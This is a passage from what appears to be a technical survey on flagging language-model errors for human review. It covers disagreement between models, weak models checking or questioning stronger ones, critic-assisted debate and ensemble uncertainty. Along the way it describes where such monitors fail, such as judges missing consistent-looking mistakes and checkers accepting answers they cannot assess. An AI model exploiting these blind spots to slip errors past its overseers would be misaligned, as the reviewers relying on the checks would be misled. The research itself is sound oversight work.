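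5. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the small model's internal activations, without access to the large model.

The two models' entropies tend to rise and fall together, so without the narrow band the classifier could score well from the small model's entropy alone. Ahdritz and colleagues also used Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training cutoff, so that neither model could have memorised them.

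The table gives AUROCs for classifiers trained on Wikipedia and tested on four kinds of text. The AUROCs measure how well the small model's activations predict the large model's confidence, regardless of whether either model was right.

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Program code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
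| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

A cut-off on the small model's own entropy scored only 0.54 to 0.59 on Wikipedia. The small models therefore contain information about what is knowable that isn't visible in their output probabilities. But the test was easier than real use, because it left out every token on which the large model's entropy fell between the two groups. Accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 85% to about 75% when those tokens were included and the groups were divided by a single boundary at 1 bit.

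Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither training nor a large model. They completed a copy of the prompt with one of the small model's own guesses, put it in front of the original prompt, and checked whether the model repeated the guess. A model that lacks the relevant fact should be more likely to do so. The method's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B but at most 0.54 for the Pythia models, where the small model's entropy did as well or better.

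The design's main weakness is that large models also have gaps in their knowledge. If both models are uncertain, there may be many good continuations, or there may be one right answer that neither model has learned. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their aleatoric label covers both cases. The second case is dangerous for a reviewer, because a flag that discounts aleatoric uncertainty would miss it. The epistemic label can also mislead, since a large model can be confident and wrong.

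They tried to build a test set with known labels, using prompts with one right answer, such as "Stockholm is located in", and prompts with many, such as "Sweden is home to". They could not make the prompts varied enough or get the models to behave as expected. The labels therefore depend on the large model alone.

### How often a different token changes the reasoning

*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose different tokens and how often the difference changes the meaning. The study used 7.6 million tokens of reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and checked which token a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same series would have written at each position. Where the choices differed, the large model finished the sentence from each token, and a third model judged whether the two versions differed in meaning, logic or conclusion.

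| Task | Tokens that differ | Tokens that change the reasoning | Share of differences that change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% | 42% |
| Programming | 10.3% | 4.7% | 46% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% | 48% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% | 46% |

Fu and colleagues emphasise that only a small share of all tokens change the reasoning. But nearly half of the differences between the models do. The rest are variations such as "let us" for "let's", and flagging every difference would raise a false alarm on each of these.

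A change in the reasoning isn't necessarily an error. One of Fu and colleagues' examples is a sum that involves 9999². The large model writes that the square is hard and rewrites the expression, whereas the small model's token leads straight to a value for the square. Either route could give the right result. The labels use the large model's reasoning as the standard, whether or not it is correct, and they take into account only the text up to the end of the sentence.

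Small differences add up over a long answer. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the large model solved 57% of the problems and the small one 12%, although they choose the same token about nine times in ten. The large model's answers averaged about 15,200 tokens, so at the rate for mathematics, an average answer contains more than 400 points where the small model would have taken the reasoning in a different direction. No person could review them all, so an overseer would have to combine the differences into one score for the answer or compare only the conclusions.

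Fu and colleagues used their labels to decide when the large model should take over from the small one. They trained a small network to predict, from the small model's outputs and activations, which tokens would change the reasoning. The small model's entropy was one useful clue, since it was on average 3.8 times higher at those tokens than elsewhere. The combined system solved 55% of the AIME problems while using the large model for 12.4% of tokens. When they instead trained the network to react to every difference between the two models, accuracy was 40%, though the large model wrote slightly more of the text.

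### Memorised text

Two models' probabilities can also differ widely where there is neither a better answer nor a mistake. Suppose a large model has memorised an identifier, a long string of random characters, from a web page. It may give each next token a probability of 0.99, while a small model that has not memorised the string gives 0.05. Contrastive decoding would score these tokens highly, and Ahdritz and colleagues' method would label the small model's uncertainty epistemic, a confusion they acknowledge. With the small model as the checking model, cross-model perplexity would be 20 and would probably trigger a flag, even though the string may be an exact copy that needs no correction.

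The gap is reliable enough that researchers have used it to find memorised text. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), they used three methods to generate hundreds of thousands of passages with the largest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ranked the passages in several ways and inspected 100 of the highest-ranked for each combination of generation method and ranking. Ranking by the large model's perplexity alone turned up 9, 3 and 39 memorised passages for the three generation methods. Ranking by the ratio of the large model's log-perplexity to that of the smallest GPT-2 turned up 41, 42 and 58.

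The comparison helps because a large model also gives high probability to dull text, such as one sentence repeated many times. A small model gives that text equally high probability, so the ratio filters it out. Comparing the large model with an ordinary file-compression program worked even better, finding 59, 46 and 67 memorised passages, so a second measure of surprise can evidently be useful here without any knowledge of the subject.

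Larger models memorise more. The same GPT-2 study looked at web addresses that appeared repeatedly in a single training document. The largest model reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times, and the smallest, given the same prompt, reproduced none. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that, within a model family, larger models memorise two to five times as much as smaller ones.

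The differences can be far greater for a particular text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that they would reproduce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this throughout each book. Passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the first Harry Potter novel for Llama 3.1 70B, 25% for the earlier LLaMA 65B and 0.4% for Pythia 12B. The 1% threshold is demanding, because a model must give the 50 tokens an average probability of about 91% each to reach it.

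The two LLaMA models are almost the same size, so an overseer can't predict such gaps from size alone. A larger model doesn't always memorise more of a given book, either. At a threshold of 50%, Cooper and colleagues could extract 0.12% of the novel *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B and 0.26% from the smaller Pythia 12B. These gaps would help an overseer find leaked personal details or copied prose, but one looking for wrong answers would have to filter them out.

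## When the checking model is the weaker one

The most capable model available has no stronger model to check it, and when a weaker model does the checking, most disagreements come from the checker's mistakes. On questions with one right answer, however many options there are, precision (the share of disagreements in which the answering model is wrong) can't exceed the answering model's error rate divided by the checking model's. If the answering model is wrong on 5 questions in 100 and the checking model is wrong on 30, the answering model is right on at least 25 of those 30. Those 25 disagreements are false alarms, so precision is at most 5 in 30.

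A weaker checker could still be useful if it gets some questions right that the stronger model gets wrong, or if it can spot errors in answers that it couldn't have produced. The limit above also doesn't apply when an operator asks the checker for a verdict on the answer instead of a second answer to compare, because a checker can judge an answer correctly even when its own would have been wrong.

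### Questions that smaller models get right

Larger models are more accurate on average, but not on every question. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared five sizes of BERT, an early Google language model. One task was MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a simple comparison, the smaller BERT-BASE was right and BERT-LARGE wrong on 4.5% of questions, and the reverse was true on 7%. BERT-LARGE was therefore wrong on about 39% of the questions that only one of the two models got right, compared with about 16% of all questions. Flagging those questions for review would find its errors more efficiently than reviewing questions at random.

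However, much of this difference is noise from training. Two copies of BERT-BASE that differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training gave different answers on 8% of questions, although their accuracies were only 0.1 points apart. A second copy of BERT-LARGE might have caught about as many errors as BERT-BASE did, with fewer false alarms.

Zhong and colleagues trained 50 models of each size and measured how often each size got each question right, looking for questions on which a smaller model was reliably better. They estimated how large a difference chance would produce by comparing groups that mixed the two sizes. BERT-MINI, the smallest, was better than BERT-LARGE on at least 4% of the MNLI questions, although BERT-LARGE was 10 points more accurate overall. Faulty labels explain only some of these cases. The researchers found no pattern in the correctly labelled ones,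 so an operator would not have known in advance where to trust BERT-MINI.

Other researchers looked for inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a whole task. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest that drew 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. In one winning task, the prompt redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and the model must answer a question that depends on the new meaning. In another, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including the misspelling "prios". Small models usually copied the misspelling, but larger ones more often corrected it to "priors". The small models had no extra knowledge, but their weaker expectations about what a sentence should look like let them follow the instruction.

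Many of these trends reversed in still larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the eleven tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters and five times the training compute of the contest's models. Only four still showed inverse scaling. A weak checker's advantage on a task may therefore disappear when the operator upgrades the answering model.

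Smaller models can still beat larger ones on particular problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion, averaging 66.1% against 41.5%. Selecting problems on which small models did well probably exaggerates the difference. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares smaller and larger models that read images, one type of question at a time, and reports that the smaller model did better in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). The rate was 14% on BLINK, a test of visual perception, but about 1% on school science questions.

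Such reversals can be useful if there is a way to tell when to trust the smaller model. *SynConfRoute* (2026) describes a system that kept a 3-billion-parameter model's code completions when that model was confident and sent the other tasks to a 480-billion-parameter model. The combination solved more tasks than the large model alone. Even after a further check that the code was syntactically valid, 89 confident but wrong completions remained among 833 tasks.

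It is usually hard to tell which model to trust on a given question. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tests programs that choose a model for each question. On 410 questions that few of the candidate models could answer, two of the better-known programs were only 24.6% and 23.2% accurate. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found a similar weakness across 21 methods and suggests that the question alone may not contain enough information to choose a model. Seeing the models' answers helps only partly. *OrchSLM* (2026) combined the answers of up to seven small models. Adding models kept raising the chance that at least one was right, but accuracy usually peaked with three or four. Further models also gave some wrong answers consistently, which made the right one harder to pick out.

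### Spotting an error without being able to avoid it

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, multiplying two primes to confirm a factorisation takes far less work than finding them. There is no such shortcut for checking facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models were better at verifying facts than at producing them only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training.

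In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models judge each other's work. They had 15 models answer about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then had each model judge solutions from all 15. The judging model was given the question and the full solution, but not the right answer, and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

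The judges detected a smaller share of errors when the answering model was stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared detection rates only on problems that every answering model had got wrong at least once, so a different mix of problems doesn't explain the drop in detection. The similarity between the two Qwen models might explain part of it, but the same trend appeared with nearly all the judges and in all three subjects.

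Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other easily spotted mistakes. Strong models were more likely to miss something early, such as a case in a proof, and then reason consistently from the mistake. A judge that checks whether each step follows from the last will find little wrong with such a solution.

The judges accepted most correct solutions, and nearly all of those from the strongest models. A weak judge of a strong model therefore tends to miss errors without raising many false alarms. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the judge rejects 17% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones. Reviewers receive the 35 rejected answers, of which 17 are wrong, for a precision of 49% and a recall of 17%. Now suppose the weak model instead answers the questions itself with 70% accuracy. If the questions are yes-or-no and the two models' errors are independent,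 reviewers receive the 340 answers on which the models disagree, of which 70 are wrong. An operator with little time for review may prefer the judge's verdicts, even though the judge misses 83 of the 100 errors.

How well a model judges a solution also depends partly on its ability to solve the problem. The judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and when they rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, their working contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily as the judge's problem-solving ability rose. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected) levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

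A better judge may add little when the answering model is strong. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B by discarding the solutions that each rejected and measuring the accuracy of the rest. With strong answering models, the two judges gave similar results because neither helped much, raising accuracy by at most about ten percentage points.

### Questioning the answer before judging it

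A checking model can do more than read a finished solution. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, let it question the answering model about multiple-choice questions:

1. The answering model chooses an option and supports it with three to five separate claims and a short argument.
2. The checking model accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the claim it finds weakest.
3. After a challenge, the answering model defends the claim or changes its answer, and the checking model decides again. It gets up to 12 turns.

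An answer counts as high-confidence if the checking model accepts it and the answering model has never changed it. The operator can send the rest to a person or a stronger model.

A weaker checker worked well on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions on which Ding found many stable errors. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the larger Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet's high-confidence answers were right 84.2% of the time and its other answers 52.2%, a difference of 32.0 points. With GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was 34.8 points.

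The questioning also caught confident errors. On 142 of the 198 questions, Sonnet gave the same answer all eight times it was asked, and 12 of those answers were wrong. A version of the protocol that told Haiku to challenge more readily left 35 of the 142 questions outside the high-confidence group, including 8 of the 12 errors. That is a precision of 23% and a recall of 67% on errors that resampling Sonnet could not reveal. The questioning was less useful for correcting answers. On those 35 questions, Sonnet's final answers under questioning were right 22 times, compared with 27 for its repeated answers.

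The results were very different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields.

| Answering model | Checking model | Share high-confidence | Accuracy of high-confidence answers | Accuracy of the rest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% | −7.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | +27.9 |

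With Sonnet and Haiku, the high-confidence answers were less accurate than the rest. A reviewer who read only the rest would have found errors at a lower rate than one who read answers at random.

Sedoc and colleagues attribute the reversal to Haiku's lack of knowledge. On their account, Haiku could challenge an answer only if it had some knowledge of the subject, which was more likely on the easier questions. It accepted the answers it couldn't evaluate, and those were more often wrong.

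The GPQA results fit this explanation. The same two models worked well there, so a checker can be useful even when it is weaker than the answering model. Its usefulness seems to depend on whether it knows enough about the questions.

The three pairings on Humanity's Last Exam don't isolate the checker's effect, because the answering model changes too. The first two pairings also use models from a single company, while the third uses models from two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may not be much weaker than GPT-5.5. Sonnet was right on only 20.1% of the questions, about what guessing among five options would give. If it was mostly guessing, its right answers may have been no better argued than its wrong ones, so even a good checker would have had trouble telling them apart. That could explain a difference near zero, but not a clearly negative one.

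The negative difference may be partly due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues give confidence intervals for GPQA but not for this exam. If Sonnet and Haiku worked on the same 513 questions as the strongest pair, a 95% interval for their difference would run from about −14 points to about zero. Even the strongest pair had a difference of −24.3 points on engineering, which had only 25 questions.

One GPQA comparison holds the answering model fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high-confidence answers were 6.6 points more accurate than the rest when the small Flash-Lite model was the checker, and 17.3 points more accurate when GPT-5.5-pro was. That supports the explanation, but Gemini made only about 11 errors in the first case and 14 in the second. The run with GPT-5.5-pro also allowed up to six attempts per question, so the checker was not the only difference between the runs.

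A more direct test would have Haiku answer the exam questions itself. If the explanation is right, Haiku should do worse on the questions where it accepted Sonnet's answer than on those where it raised a challenge. Sedoc and colleagues report no such test. They suggest that a collapsing difference can warn an operator, without an answer key, that the questions are too hard for the checker. But calculating the difference requires knowing which answers are right, so the operator would need at least a sample of checked answers.

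### Accepting, rejecting or deferring

The answers Haiku approved were 84% accurate on one set of questions and 15% accurate on another. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out what an operator should do when a weak check is a more stable indicator of accuracy. Their weak check gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1. The operator can accept the answer, reject it, or defer to a strong check, such as review by a person.

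Let one strong check cost 1, accepting a wrong answer cost a, and rejecting a right answer cost b. If w is the probability that the answer is right, the expected costs are

accept: a(1 − w)

reject: bw

defer: 1

Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs a times as much as a review, and rejecting a right one costs b times as much. The cheapest policy rejects answers with scores below 1/b, accepts those above 1 − 1/a and sends the rest for review, as long as the first threshold is no higher than the second. If a is 20 and b is 5, the policy rejects answers below 0.2, accepts those above 0.95 and sends everything in between for review.

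The calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated, but calibration isn't enough. If 90% of all answers are right, a check that gives every answer a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but the operator in the example would have to review everything. A useful check must also give many scores close to 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

They also propose a version that doesn't assume calibration. The operator sets one target for the share of wrong answers that the system accepts and another for the share of right answers that it rejects. The system adjusts its thresholds after each strong check. For example, it raises the acceptance threshold if the check shows that an answer above it is wrong. The system also runs the strong check on a random sample of the answers it would have accepted or rejected, since its mistakes on those answers would otherwise go undetected.

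Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates stay below the targets plus an allowance that shrinks as evidence accumulates. This allowance is still about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers, at 95% confidence, with a step size of 0.05 and random checks on 10% of the clear cases. The method did much better in practice. On mathematics problems with targets of 5%, the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.3%.

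On small Sudoku puzzles, a strong check of every step gave 44.2% accuracy and took 5.32 checks per puzzle. The adaptive method reached 43.1% with 2.87 checks, while the weak check alone reached 33.6%. The method saved less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks.

The guarantee covers the average over all outputs, so a system could accept only 5% of wrong answers overall but most of the wrong answers in a subject where the weak check fails. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds depend only on the score, not on the content of the question.

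### Giving a weak judge something to check

A disagreement is more useful if it comes with a reason that a weak judge can test. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a setup in which a strong model answers a question and a second copy of it acts as a critic, arguing that the answer is right or wrong. A weaker model then judges the answer without having to find the error itself.

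In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a programming problem on which a critic helped the judge. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program treated a total as impossible only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge traced the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so a tree with three nodes can't have a total of 3. The judge confirmed the formula, traced that case through the program and rejected the program.

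Earlier experiments with critics and debates had mixed results. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and co-authors found gains when the judge couldn't see a passage that the debaters could quote. Kenton and co-authors found weak or no gains when the judge had all the relevant information.

In the new experiments, the judge could always see the problem and the proposed answer. The tasks were competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a condition in which the answering model defended its answer without a critic. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall separately for right and wrong answers, then weights the two groups equally. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had done its own checking.

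| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
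| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In all three successful pairs, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

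Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tests the criticism instead of just summarising it. In one failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result when n was 0, but the gpt-oss-20B judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case for n = 0 that the program didn't contain.

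Both conditions held in all three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so these five pairs can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The successful pairs may also have succeeded because their judges were more capable. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both conditions on a sample of labelled answers before relying on a critic.

A critic that is a copy of the answering model may share its errors. The critics erred mostly by approving wrong answers, and a judge that follows such a critic will miss the same errors. A weaker or differently trained critic might share fewer of the answering model's errors, but it would still have to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

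A judge also can't settle every disagreement by checking individual claims. In pilot debates on mathematics, models often reached the right final answer through illogical steps, so a judge could confirm the critic's objection to a step and still be wrong to reject the answer. Elasky and colleagues suggest grading the steps separately. They have not yet tested critics on research proposals or long experimental plans, where no program can check whether the judge was right.

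## Novel inputs and ensembles of similar models

The fourth premise is that a flag keeps working on inputs unlike anything in the models' training data. The usual argument is that training determines a model's behaviour only on inputs like its training examples. On other inputs, the output depends on arbitrary factors such as the model's random initial weights, so separately trained models should disagree.

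Suppose the data are three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The curves y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/2 both pass through all three, and between x = 0 and x = 2 they never differ by more than 0.2. At x = 5, the first gives 5 and the second gives 35. The gap between them shows that x = 5 is far from the data, which neither curve shows on its own.

However, the argument fails if both curves come from a method that only fits straight lines, because they would then be the same line and agree at x = 5 whether or not the truth was a straight line. Models disagree on novel inputs only if their training could have led to different predictions there. Researchers have mostly tested this on ensembles of similar models, which differ in little more than their random seed, the number that sets a training run's random choices.

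### Deep ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), the recipe has three steps:

1. Set up several neural networks of the same design, usually five, with different random starting weights.
2. Train each on all the data, in a different random order, with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.
3. Average their predicted probabilities.

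Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, as Christiano and colleagues later did with reward models. Resampling made Lakshminarayanan's results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and different starting weights and data orders already made the networks varied enough.

They then tested the ensembles on classes missing from the training data. Networks trained on handwritten digits had to classify letters, those trained on house numbers had to classify photos of objects, and those trained on dogs had to classify photos of other things. In each test, predictions on the unfamiliar classes became less certain as the ensemble grew. In the digit and house-number tests, an alternative method that creates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network remained overconfident on some inputs.

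These tests measured the entropy of the average prediction, which mixes disagreement with each network's own uncertainty. But Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found that the networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. The networks could only answer with digits, so they were wrong on every letter, and disagreement was least likely to reveal their errors on novel inputs that resembled familiar ones.

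### When disagreement equals the error rate

Under the assumptions of query by committee, the rate of disagreement equals the rate of error. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the two rates are also nearly equal in ordinary neural networks. They trained pairs of networks of the same design and counted how often the two gave different labels to new images. The rates need not match, since two networks that are each wrong on a third of the images could disagree on anywhere from none to two-thirds of them. The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes.

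| What differed between the two training runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

An operator could therefore estimate a network's error rate without an answer key by training it a second time.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate between two random training runs equals the error rate of one random run if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. For example, two random runs disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the images that 80% of runs label "cat" and 20% label "dog". If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these images are cats and 20% are dogs. A random run is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. When a share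 q of runs label an image "cat" and the rest label it "dog", both rates equal 2q(1 − q), so they match over the whole collection.

The disagreement rate and the error rate match only on average. On each image in the example, two runs disagree 32% of the time, but a run is wrong 20% of the time if the image shows a cat and 80% if it shows a dog, so disagreement can't distinguish the two cases. Disagreement also misses many errors. With two possible labels and equally accurate networks, the answering model is wrong in half of the disagreements. If the disagreement rate also equals the error rate, flagging disagreements catches exactly half of that model's errors.

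Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration tends to fail where an operator most needs it. Suppose 80% of runs again answer "cat" on a new kind of image, but only 30% of the images are cats. Two runs still disagree 32% of the time, but the error rate is now 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 62%.

Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photos of the same ten classes. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose on both sets, and it was markedly worse on CINIC-10. They also call Jiang and colleagues' method of estimating error from disagreement circular, because it relies on the ensemble being calibrated on the new data. Checking this requires labels for that data, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge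 this problem.

Jiang and colleagues' own tests on shifted data gave mixed results. They trained networks on one style of image (photos, artworks, cartoons or sketches of the same seven classes) and tested them on all four. For networks pretrained on a large general collection of photos, the equality held roughly for most combinations. It failed when networks trained on photos were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photos.

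Kirsch and Gal's results are less discouraging for ranking outputs, because the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement even on the shifted set.

### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer because all its members have the same limitation, as with the method that only fits straight lines. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows this with a deep ensemble trained on artificial data. The true curve rises and falls more than seven times between x = 0 and x = 0.4, where the data have almost no noise. Beyond 0.4, the curve is simple but the data are noisy.

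Training favors simpler functions, and the networks failed to recover the curve on the left in similar ways, so the ensemble showed little disagreement there. Each network also estimated how noisy the data were and included its own error in that estimate. The ensemble therefore reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty where the reverse was true. A reviewer who trusted this split would skip the region where the networks had the most left to learn.

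In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026), Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo try to measure how much of a language model's ignorance is hidden in this way. They start from the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text isn't fully predictable. The loss above this minimum is reducible, and for a calibrated model it measures epistemic uncertainty.

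They then combine several models by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The combined prediction never has a higher loss than its members have on average. The difference is the ensemble's spread, and it splits the reducible loss in two:

average member loss − floor = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − floor)

The first bracket contains the spread, which is the visible part, and the second contains the invisible part that remains after the members are combined. The table shows the calculation for two models choosing between two tokens, one of which is certain to be right.

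| Model 1's probability for the right token | Model 2's probability for the right token | Average loss | Loss of the combination | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

Spread depends only on the models' predictions, so an operator can compute it without knowing the right token. It is zero in the last two rows, although the models are badly wrong in one and nearly right in the other.

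### How the two parts change with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured spread in 72 groups of public models, with 7 million to 671 billion parameters, and in small models of their own that process text one character at a time. Most groups contained separate training runs of one design or close variants, but the Qwen groups paired models of similar size from two generations. The test text came from web pages collected in August 2026, to limit overlap with the training data.

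Both parts of the reducible loss fell as models grew, each roughly following a power law N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. A larger exponent α means a faster fall.

| Models | Exponent for spread | Exponent for the invisible part | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% (10–20%) |
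| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen pairs | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Character models | 0.08 | 0.17 | 13% (11–14%) |

Making the Delphi models ten times larger cuts the disagreement between them by about 37% and the reducible error that disagreement doesn't reveal by about 53%. Disagreement therefore shrinks as the models improve, but it reveals a growing share of their remaining reducible error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles become more useful at larger sizes.

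The share is still small, at most about 14% for the largest Delphi models, which have 9.7 billion parameters. Most of the gap between these models and a perfect predictor therefore produces no disagreement between training runs. A flag could still catch more than 14% of wrong answers, because the loss is an average over every token, and a small error in a probability adds to it even when the most probable token is right.

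The claim that the visible share grows depends on the floor, which nobody knows. The fit to the public models put it at 0.317 nats per byte of text (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the lowest loss of any tested model, since a perfect predictor can't do worse than a real model. The table shows the visible share for three training runs of Delphi under different assumptions. It uses a standard correction to estimate the spread of a very large ensemble.

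| Assumed floor (nats per byte) | 447 million parameters | 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

With a floor of zero, the visible share shrinks with model size instead of growing. A zero floor is unrealistic because it would make text perfectly predictable, and for the public families the trend reverses only at floors of about 0.20 or lower. Within the plausible range of floors, growth can be anything from slight to substantial. Uncertainty about the floor also affects the prediction that, beyond some size, two Pythia models will predict text better than one model twice as large. That size could be anywhere from about 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per model. The shrinking of the spread doesn't depend on the floor.

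### Unfamiliar text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how spread changes on less familiar material by giving the models chess games, folk tunes in text notation, chemical formulas written as strings, and computer-checkable mathematical proofs. Spread was higher than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times higher, and still fell with model size. This is the most direct support for the fourth premise in language models, but it has two weaknesses. The material was specialised but not necessarily novel, since the models may have seen such material in training. Higher spread also doesn't show that disagreement reveals a larger share of the errors, because the errors it doesn't reveal may have risen too.

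In a separate test on ordinary text, the researchers checked whether spread shows where a model has most to learn. They measured how far each prediction was from a stronger reference model's, then tried to predict this distance from the spread, from the entropy of a single model, and from its internal activations, with a method adapted from Ahdritz and colleagues. The scores are R², the share of the variation in this distance that a signal explains. A score of zero is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse.

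| Largest models tested | Spread | One model's entropy | One model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Qwen pairs | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

Spread did best for the larger public models, but entropy did better than spread for the character models at every size. A plausible reason for entropy's weakness in large models is that a single model's entropy includes aleatoric uncertainty, and less of a large model's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The test can't detect anything that the reference model has also failed to learn.

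Spread also fell more slowly on tokens that are hard to predict, so a growing share of the disagreement between similar models occurs on those tokens.

### Ensembles of unequal models

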